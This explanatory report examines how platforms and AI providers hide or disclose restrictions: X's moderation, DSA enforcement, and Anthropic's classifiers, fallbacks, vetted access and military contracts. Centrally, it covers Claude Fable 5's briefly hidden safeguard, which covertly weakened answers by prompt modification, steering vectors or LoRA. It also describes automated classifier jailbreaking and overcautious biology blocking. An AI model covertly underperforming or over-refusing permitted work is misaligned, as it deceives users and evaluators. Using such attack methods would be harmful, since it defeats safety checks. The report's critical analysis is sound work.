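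Mekić also used the GDPR to demand the notes that X's internal moderation system held about him. X supplied them but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* dates the appeal ruling to 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how the judges read the full notes and assessed each redaction. X could not show how letting Mekić see the labels on his own posts would help anyone get round its systems, and some of its spam labels were out of date. The court let X withhold employees' names. It also let X give only the dates of automated actions, because people who run bots could learn from the exact times how fast the system reacts. The ruling suggests that when an outsider can read everything a company wants to keep secret, only a small part may prove dangerous to disclose.

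Mekić's restriction was also unusually easy to prove, because anyone could type his name and see that he was missing. But Leerssen warns that users may struggle to prove a subtle demotion in a recommendation feed. Platforms submit their statements of reasons to the Act's public Transparency Database, which researchers can use to count reported restrictions. However, a company that hides a restriction from the user is unlikely to report it to the database.

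Regulators and researchers can get more data than a single user can. In February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to give researchers data on the reach and engagement of posts about Hungary's election, according to Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026). The nurse had no data on reach. With numbers for thousands of comparable posts, a researcher could look for a group that does suspiciously badly, though she would still have to rule out that those posts were just dull.

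The European Commission had already fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists misleading paid checkmarks and a poor advertising archive among the breaches. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, the remaining breach was that researchers could no longer get data independently and met obstacles when they applied to X for it. The Commission therefore fined X partly for making itself hard to check, but not for hiding restrictions from users like Mekić.

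Even this decision isn't settled, because X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls the case the first challenge to DSA enforcement to reach that court, and explains why the American government wants to support the challenge. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was ready to defend its position, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

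Meta avoided a fine by promising changes. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made those promises binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that people who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Ströbele Romero (2026) objects in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that the problem of wrongful account suspensions remains unsolved. A better appeal form also doesn't help users who don't know that Meta has demoted their posts.

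Other cases were still open in early December 2026. The European Commission (2026) had announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns scam advertisements, for which Meta could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

### When the policy becomes a prompt

Platforms have mostly automated moderation with classifiers, which contain no readable policy. In a different method, called policy-as-prompt, the platform writes its policy in ordinary language, gives it to a language model along with a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and returns an explanation with each decision. Staff can change a rule by editing the policy's text instead of retraining a classifier.

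Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) doubt that moderation becomes more accountable just because a model applies a policy that people can read. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, they argue, without an experiment, that the enforced policy can differ from the published one for several reasons. Staff have to rewrite a policy so that a model interprets it as intended, and may then settle in one prompt questions that moderators used to discuss. The model developer's instructions also outrank the platform's, so a platform could publish its exact prompt and still leave out some of what decides a case.

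Communities run by volunteers have more to lose, because on many forums the members who write the rules also apply them, and they revise a rule when a hard case shows that it works badly. Neumann and colleagues expect that handing this work to a model would weaken that habit, and that people might start wording their rules to suit the model. Some moderators may also keep their prompts private to prevent evasion, which would hide rules that were once debated openly. The paper recommends testing how much decisions change when the wording changes, and using models only to assist people, who can be held accountable for decisions. These models weren't yet widely used to moderate on their own, because of cost, bias and weaker results outside English.

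The explanation a model generates with each decision could, in principle, fill in much of an Article 17 statement automatically. But a model can write a plausible reason whether or not that reason led to the decision, so a user who appeals may be contesting a reason that played no part in it.

### Posts and answers

The tests on Twitter worked because a post exists separately from what the platform does to it. A user knows what she posted, and another account can check whether it is visible. A chatbot user has no original to compare with the answer she receives. If a fallback handles the parent's question about paracetamol, the better reply she might have had is never written. Comparing her answer with a friend's helps only a little, since a model often words its answer differently each time. An overseer would need either a reference model, meaning a copy known to lack the suspected change,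 or many answers and a suitable statistical test.

Chatbots are easier to test than social media in one way, because a researcher can put the same question to a model a thousand times, from several accounts, and vary one word at a time. Posting Mekić's message a thousand times from his account would have looked like spam and might have caused a new restriction.

The problem with cross-check applies almost unchanged to AI. An AI company that grants exceptions to selected customers also has to decide who gets on the list, and outsiders who test the system from an ordinary account will see only the ordinary rule. Telling users about restrictions matters even more than it did on social media. Article 17 was written for material that users provide, so it may not cover a chatbot's reply. Mekić found out about his restriction because other people went looking for him, but the parent reads her answer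 alone, so nobody else is likely to notice a problem with it.

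## How do API terms turn into access controls?

A business must accept a contract before it can use a model through an API. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's Vertex cloud platform prohibited them from using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model without Anthropic's express approval. The terms also banned reverse engineering, a restriction that can matter to people who want to test the service, and limited use to countries that Anthropic supported.

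Anthropic has trouble detecting when someone breaks these clauses. If a customer trains a rival model on Claude's answers, the training happens on the customer's own computers, and Anthropic sees only the customer's questions. It can sue once it finds out, but a lawsuit against a company abroad is slow and won't take back the answers. So the ban on such training does little to stop a company that is willing to lie, and mainly restrains companies that meant to comply anyway or whose investors and lawyers would object to a breach.

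According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from places it doesn't serve, including China, kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder cited a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of Chinese companies used subsidiaries in Singapore to get round controls on American technology. Anthropic responded by tightening its terms to exclude any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operates.

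To apply this clause, someone has to trace a company's owners. Suppose a Chinese company owns 40 per cent of a start-up in Singapore and all of a Dutch fund that holds another 30 per cent. The total is 70 per cent, so the start-up is excluded, but nobody could tell this from its address or payment card. The clause therefore has little effect unless Anthropic checks identity and ownership and closes the accounts that fail. Outsiders can read the 50 per cent threshold and see when Anthropic introduced it, but they can't see how thoroughly Anthropic checks or how many companies it has turned away.

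### One request, from account to answer

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and published a detailed description of its safeguards. Suppose the parent had asked it her question about paracetamol that day.

The system would first check a parent's account. She would need to be in a supported country and on a plan that included Fable. Anthropic included it in paid subscriptions until 22 June and planned to charge for it separately after that. If she failed this check, she might see an error message or not find Fable in the menu, and she could easily mistake a pricing decision for a safety rule. Her account also determines which safeguards apply, because vetted customers get fewer.

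Classifiers would then check her question without her seeing it. They looked for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The distillation classifier partly turns the contract's ban on training competing models into a filter. But the ban concerns what customers do with the answers, and the classifier can only assess whether their requests look like attempted copying. It might therefore flag a university that sends 50,000 similar questions for a harmless study and miss a competitor that spreads its questions over hundreds of accounts.

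Fable would answer unless a classifier reacted. In that case, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, would answer instead, and the system would notify the user of the switch. Anthropic had set Fable to switch to Opus 4.8 for most biology and chemistry requests, so a question about a medicine dose could well have triggered the switch. The user would probably still get a useful answer, and she would know that it came from a weaker model.

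She might also get a refusal. Anthropic can set the classifiers to block a request outright, as it did for some of its own tests. The model might also decline because of its training, even if no classifier flags the request. In that case, she would get no notice of a fallback.

Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. It wants to find attacks spread across many requests that may each look harmless. It promises to log every time a person looks at the data and not to train models on it. The parent could learn this from the published policy but not from the reply on her screen.

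The visible fallback passes the earlier check because it notifies people when a rule affects them. But another safeguard in Fable initially gave no notice. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that an outcry led Anthropic to make it visible.

### How the biology filter became narrower

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The average is low mainly because most people don't ask about biology or hacking, so a biology teacher could still have triggered the fallback all day. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the excessive blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

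*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious actor substantial help that was unavailable elsewhere. A narrower filter would have required more research and delayed the release by weeks or months.

The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define what it should catch, and described harmless uses in more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Then they checked that it still generally flagged dangerous material. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now usually reach Fable. Questions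 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Opus 5 as of the August update), so Anthropic concedes that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 85 per cent figure is a relative reduction. If 1,000 requests in a sample fell back before the update, about 150 would do so afterwards, but the figure doesn't show how many of those 150 were harmless. An outsider could have made her own estimate by saving a set of biology questions in June, noting which ones caused a fallback, and sending them again in August. Starting in August would have been too late, because the old classifier was no longer available for comparison. Anthropic's post names the subjects that remain restricted but doesn't reproduce the constitution, so outsiders can't see exactly what triggers a fallback.

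The visible notices probably helped get the filter changed, since users knew what to complain about. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called the interventions a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic expected some users of its new models in September to see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers who could leave arguably put more effective pressure on Anthropic than any official body did, although a parent asking a single question has much less influence than a company that spends heavily.

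### Vetted users of the same weights

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable. They have the same weights and price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but Mythos has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it first to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, and said it would expand access in consultation with the US government. It also planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still in place.

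The same security question can get a full answer from Mythos and a fallback from Fable, entirely because of the access layer. This makes sense because a request that helps a hospital find a hole in its network can also help a criminal find it, and a classifier that processes only the words can't reliably tell the two apart. An identity check adds information about the person asking, but it can't establish what they will do with the answer, and somebody may steal a vetted account.

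The arrangement resembles Facebook's cross-check in that a company decides who gets a more lenient rule, but Anthropic announced its exception from the start. Outsiders could read what kinds of organisation might qualify, but they couldn't check whether Anthropic treated similar applicants alike. A rejected security researcher would need the detailed criteria, and preferably examples of accepted applicants, to argue that Anthropic had made a mistake. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in that field more permissive biology safeguards.

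Customers with good connections can also get a limit changed after they run into it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its prompts. Court records from the later military dispute show that Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. A small clinic with the same problem may only be able to report it through a feedback button.

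An overseer could also use Mythos as something close to a reference model for Fable's cybersecurity filter. Somebody with access to both could send them the same questions and see what the safeguards change. This could also test Anthropic's claim that Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos in sessions without a fallback. But the people who have access to Mythos are mostly customers who want to keep it, and an independent researcher would have to persuade Anthropic to grant her access.

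OpenAI has used both rerouting and vetting. In September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason longer before answering. Later that month, users who had selected GPT-4o complained that they were getting replies from another model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, explained that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked. OpenAI had published the general rule, but users had to ask to confirm a particular switch, whereas Fable's users were notified automatically. OpenAI rerouted conversations to give distressed people more careful answers, while Anthropic did so to withhold some of Fable's abilities.

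In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply for their teams so that they face fewer restrictions on defensive cybersecurity work. Outsiders can read about the programme and apply to it, but to find out how much it changes, they would have to compare answers from a verified and an unverified account.

### When the provider cuts off a customer

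A provider can also restrict an entire company without showing that the company broke a rule. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf was a start-up whose coding assistant ran on several companies' models. Its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company received "less than five days of notice" and lost nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. He also said Windsurf had wanted to pay for full capacity, as *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reported. Windsurf soon found other suppliers for the older models but still had no access to the new Claude 4 models.

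Anthropic first said it was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan then confirmed that the main reason was news that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

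Both accounts can be true. A company with too few chips has to turn some customers away, and one that a competitor is about to own is a natural first choice. But Windsurf lost its access over a purchase that had not happened and that fell through the following month. Windsurf might have inferred from the ban on building competing products that Anthropic was sensitive about rivals, but not that press reports about a buyer could end its supply within a week.

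Outsiders learned of the cut from Mohan's public complaint and the reason for it from an interview Kaplan gave, but they could not check how scarce the capacity was. A smaller customer might have kept quiet in the hope of regaining access.

### The military contracts

In its dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, Anthropic had a written rule but almost no means of enforcing it. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for commercial customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

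In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California calls this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once it was in use. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only through a leak.

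In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having what he called "veto power". On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

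Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

The department fought hard over a clause that Anthropic couldn't enforce, but an agency that intends to honour its contracts has reason to care what they prohibit. Officials also said that Anthropic wanted more than a clause. Under Secretary Emil Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to request an exception. In his memo justifying the designation, he warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could interfere with a model in use, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models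 of this kind.

The worry is still partly reasonable. If Anthropic had trained a limit into the weights, Claude could refuse in the middle of an operation. Like the parent, the department's engineers could not read that limit in the weights. But they have a better way to look for it, because the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" within stated limits, and describes technical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates and updates its own classifiers, and OpenAI employees with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract doesn't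 provide. It believed this combination made its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's, and said other companies had relied mainly on usage policies.

OpenAI's contractual limits look weaker than a flat ban. One sentence bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If a new policy required no human control, that sentence alone would seem to permit the use. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published text dates the directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but it contains no general statement that fixes the other rules in their present form. On 2 March OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. It also said intelligence agencies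 such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

The technical safeguards give OpenAI a chance to notice a breach, which Anthropic lacked, but it's hard to judge how good that chance is. A request to summarise a person's phone records may look the same in a lawful investigation as in a surveillance programme covering millions of people, so a classifier would need information about the purpose to tell them apart. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater". OpenAI says its own experts will watch the system and improve it. Outsiders can't test either view, because the work is classified and OpenAI hasn't published the classifiers' rules or said that it will report what they catch.

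The public can therefore read the wording OpenAI chose to quote from its limits, but can't check whether the safeguards enforce those limits. More is known about Anthropic's arrangement, largely because the lawsuit produced emails and sworn statements. Those records show that Anthropic had no technical control, but they can't show that the department followed the policy.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have disagreed about the designations. On 27 August Lin struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The administration also seemed divided. A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi,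 *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. The majority also rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argued the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings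 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the military contracts that the upheld designation covers.

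## What happened when Anthropic hid a safeguard in Claude Fable 5?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic described Fable's safeguards in two documents, a launch post and a system card. The safeguard that soon caused an outcry appeared only in the system card. In the launch post, Anthropic listed the three subjects already mentioned (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) and promised to tell users about every fallback. The system card, a 319-page technical report on the model's abilities and risks, described a fourth restricted subject on page 13.

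This was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, reproduces the original passage from Section 1.5. Fable would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

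These small percentages could still mean many weakened answers for a few customers. Suppose 100,000 organisations send 1,000 requests each. Then 0.03 per cent of the 100 million total is 30,000 requests. If fewer than 100 organisations sent nearly all of those, each would get about 300 or more weakened answers on average, close to a third of its requests. Companies that build models probably send far more requests than average, so the real share was probably lower. But a team that trains models might still have received weakened answers every day, while almost all other customers received none.

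### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic first had to recognise the requests, a step the card called detection. The card named three methods for weakening the answers but introduced them with "such as", so readers couldn't tell which ones Anthropic was using or whether there were others.

With prompt modification, the provider's software changes the text the model receives. If an engineer asks for the fastest way to spread a training run over 1,000 chips, the software might add an instruction to describe only the textbook method, without changing the message she sees on her screen.

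A steering vector changes the numbers inside the model while it works. A model turns a text into long lists of numbers, and later steps of the computation use those lists to produce the reply. Researchers can record the lists for texts that have some quality, such as expert detail, and for texts that lack it. They then subtract the second group's average from the first's, and the difference, *v*, is a steering vector. If *h* is the list for a new request at the same step, the provider can replace it with

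*h* − α*v*,

where α sets the strength. The reply will then tend to contain less expert detail, although neither the request nor the model's weights have changed.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a model with less computation by adjusting a small set of numbers instead of all the weights. In LoRA, a common version, engineers leave a large table of weights *W* unchanged, train two thin tables *B* and *A*, and use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, they hold 160,000 numbers in total, or 0.16 per cent as many. A provider can keep this addition ready and apply it only to flagged requests, so that in effect a second model, worse at one subject, answers them under the first model's name.

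A provider can switch any of these methods on for one request and off for the next. They also work at different layers, since prompt modification acts much like a system prompt, while fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the answer. So even an overseer who knew about the rule wouldn't have known which layer to examine.

The methods can also do more damage than intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, with signs of what the company calls apparent distress. Anthropic tracked those signs and found no increase in the version it launched. It could do so because it had access to the model's internal signals, while a user of a faulty prototype would have seen only a bad answer.

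### Found by reading

People learned of this safeguard from the *System Card*, not from testing Fable. In a Hacker News thread about the card, a reader quoted the paragraph describing it 52 minutes after someone posted the document. The next day, Willison (2026) linked to a post by Jonathon Ready that highlighted the same passage. Willison believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions like these before, though it may have used some without announcing them.

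The rule was public, but Anthropic had published it where few people would look, and it hid each use of the rule from the person affected. Someone who read only the launch post would reasonably have concluded that Fable always told users when a safeguard affected them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the post's omission "quite misleading". Anthropic corrected the post on the day it appeared to credit the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, and later added notices about Fable's availability at the top, but the list of classifiers still had only three subjects.

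Anthropic still deserves some credit, because it could have left the paragraph out of the card. The limit affected so little traffic that, without that disclosure, outsiders might have taken months to suspect anything, if they ever did. Other companies may draw an unfortunate lesson from this, because the outcry followed from the disclosure, and a company that imposed the same limit without disclosing it would probably have avoided the criticism.

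### Why restrict this work, and why silently?

The card gave two reasons for the limit. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its contracts also ban building competing models, and Anthropic wanted to enforce that ban against "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

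The worry about speed fits a little awkwardly with other parts of the card. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, and it did not see AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Those judgments are compatible with the worry, because a model can fall well short of both and still save a rival's engineers a great deal of time. But Anthropic seems to have been acting on a danger it expected to grow, and it published no measurement of how much Fable would help a competitor.

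The original passage didn't explain why the limit had to be silent. Anthropic explained this only when it stopped hiding the limit, in a statement that Willison quotes. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests restricted by mistake).

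This argument has merit for automated attacks on classifiers, in which software sends a request, checks whether the classifier flagged it, changes the wording and tries again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites one such method, boundary-point jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute developed and used to find prompts that broadly defeat Anthropic's classifiers. The method depends on a clear signal of success or failure. If the only sign of failure is slightly worse code, the software has little information for choosing its next attempt.

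A company with a visible classifier can compensate by making it stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin": the company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly disguised harmful request still gets caught. The dose filter, for example, might block messages scoring above 0.5 instead of 0.8. A company that doesn't tell users when its classifier acts needs less of this margin, so fewer harmless users are affected, though those users don't know it.

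Outsiders had only Anthropic's word that the false positives were few. Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't use silence against hackers too, if it protects a safeguard so well. One possible answer is that a hacker can run an exploit and see whether it works, whereas an inefficient training system may run for weeks without anyone suspecting a problem. Anthropic hasn't given an answer.

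It is also unclear whether hiding the safeguard would have fooled the companies Anthropic worried about most. One commenter under the essay predicted that a Chinese laboratory would notice the pattern within hours and treat weakened answers as refusals, while ordinary people stayed deceived. Another replied that a laboratory that had never seen Fable's full-strength answers might find the difference hard to spot. An honest researcher would have the same problem. But a large company could afford to build the same system several times and compare the results, which a doctoral student could not.

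### The objections

The most practical objection was that a hidden filter's mistakes are harder to catch and fix. When a visible filter blocks a harmless question, the user can rephrase it, go elsewhere or complain, and complaints had helped Anthropic improve its earlier filters. A silent filter produces no complaints about particular requests, so the company loses information about the filter's mistakes and some of the pressure to fix them. mkotlikov's *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* argues that a user would blame a hard problem or her own bad prompt before suspecting the filter.

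The same post points out that the 0.03 per cent figure measures how often the safeguard acts, not how often it acts on the wrong person. Anthropic would report the same figure whether 29,000 of the 30,000 requests in the example above came from competitors or from students and safety researchers.

Critics also feared that Anthropic would widen the rule. If it later added all work on smaller models, users might notice that Fable had become less helpful, but they couldn't tell a wider restriction from an ordinary decline in quality. Anthropic's consumer terms treat developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" as competing with it, which would cover much university coursework. The safeguard was meant to be much narrower, but its limits were unclear from the start because no text defined them.

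Safety researchers were among those who couldn't tell whether the safeguard covered their work. Many of them train models or study their internal workings, which a classifier can mistake for frontier development. The essay describes conversations with many friends in the field in the day after the news. Almost none of them knew whether they were affected, and they were reluctant to use Fable at all. This may have been the worst effect of the secrecy, because it fell on people whose requests the safeguard might never have touched.

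Some critics worried that academic researchers would be unable to benchmark Fable, or measure its abilities with standard tests, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An evaluator might give Fable 100 tasks in building training software and find that it solves 60. Some of the other 40 may be beyond the model, and Anthropic may have held it back on others, but the evaluator couldn't tell which from the score. Even if the safeguard affected few requests overall, it could affect many on this test, because nearly every question could fall in the restricted area. A regulator who relied on the result might seriously underestimate the model that Anthropic's own staff were using.

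Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model which secretly gets less intelligent is "categorically misaligned AI". People who work on AI safety have long worried about a model that appears to help while deliberately underperforming. Here the company, not the model, chose the underperformance, but a user would have had the same trouble noticing it. The card assesses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers if its training had gone wrong. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, even annoying ones, and asked why it hadn't used one here.

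Others were less concerned about the silence than about who would keep access to the full model. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him as arguing that the frontier would therefore still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode strengthened the claim that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, former co-lead of Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

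Howard's argument is strong if the danger lies in the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic's own research adds to that pace. It is weaker if the danger comes from careless developers, which is the concern Anthropic stressed. But the safeguard selected requests by subject, so a laboratory with excellent precautions would have received the same weakened advice as one with none. Anthropic might have been able to tell them apart by vetting, as it did in cybersecurity, although having a company decide which of its competitors are responsible enough to use its product raises obvious problems.

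The blogger thezvi defended Fable's restrictions in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the realistic alternative was no Fable at all and that anyone who disliked the limits could keep using Opus 4.8 on the same conditions as before. This argument works well for visible fallback but less well for hidden weakening, because users have to know that Fable has been weakened before they can decide that Opus would serve them better.

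### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on the evening of 10 June, less than 48 hours after the launch, according to Understanding AI. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From that week, flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The API would give developers a reason when it refused a request.

Anthropic kept the limit but added a new justification. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company now cited national security as well as its terms. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips. The original passage had mentioned chip design but not adversaries, and Section 1.5 still doesn't mention adversaries. Willison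 welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair trust.

Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that users of the new version might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. One commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon ran into what looks like one. When he asked Fable to check and fix some possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, the system switched him to Opus 4.8. He wrote that the answer was good enough that he wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. This is only one anecdote, but it shows a broader filter catching a harmless request and a notice allowing the user to report it.

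The speed of the change also weakens the case for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic had said that robust visible safeguards take time, yet it announced one within two days of the launch. It lacked time to make the classifier precise, but it evidently could have launched with a visible safeguard on 9 June by accepting more false positives, as it already had for biology.

Visible refusals also helped evaluators, although they still had many reasons to complain. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18 per cent when Opus answered the refused questions, and 55.56 per cent when every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI could publish both numbers and explain the gap because the refusals were visible. If Anthropic had silently weakened those answers,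 a tester would have had a single, lower score and might have concluded that Fable was bad at science.

Some notices were easy to miss, however. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. Anthropic can also adjust its classifiers at any time, so a score may not apply to the product a month later.

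### How the card changed

Anthropic rewrote Section 1.5 on 11 June and recorded this in a changelog at the front of the card. The company listed the affected sections and wrote that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards, and that it had since updated both their behaviour and the description. This is much better than replacing the file without comment, but it isn't a full record of the old rule.

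The new text describes only the new rule, omitting the three weakening methods and the estimates of 0.03 and 0.1 per cent. The changelog also omits that the first version was hidden from users, although it links to Anthropic's statement on X, which includes this. Anthropic deleted a footnote about how models behaved under the old safeguard as "no longer relevant". The footnote was in the discussion of the risk that Claude might undermine other developers' research, where a later investigator might well want to read it. Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, still describes the old version as involving "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

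The old passage is still available because bloggers and journalists copied it while it was online, but nobody outside Anthropic can now test how the hidden safeguard behaved. Anthropic suspended Fable on 12 June because of new US export controls, and the model returned on 1 July with the visible version of the safeguard. The hidden version was therefore in use for about three days at most.

The table applies the six checks to the safeguard at launch and after the reversal.

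| Check | Hidden version, 9 June | Visible version, from 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Yes, on page 13 of the card but not in the launch post | Yes, in the card, and the launch post still omits it |
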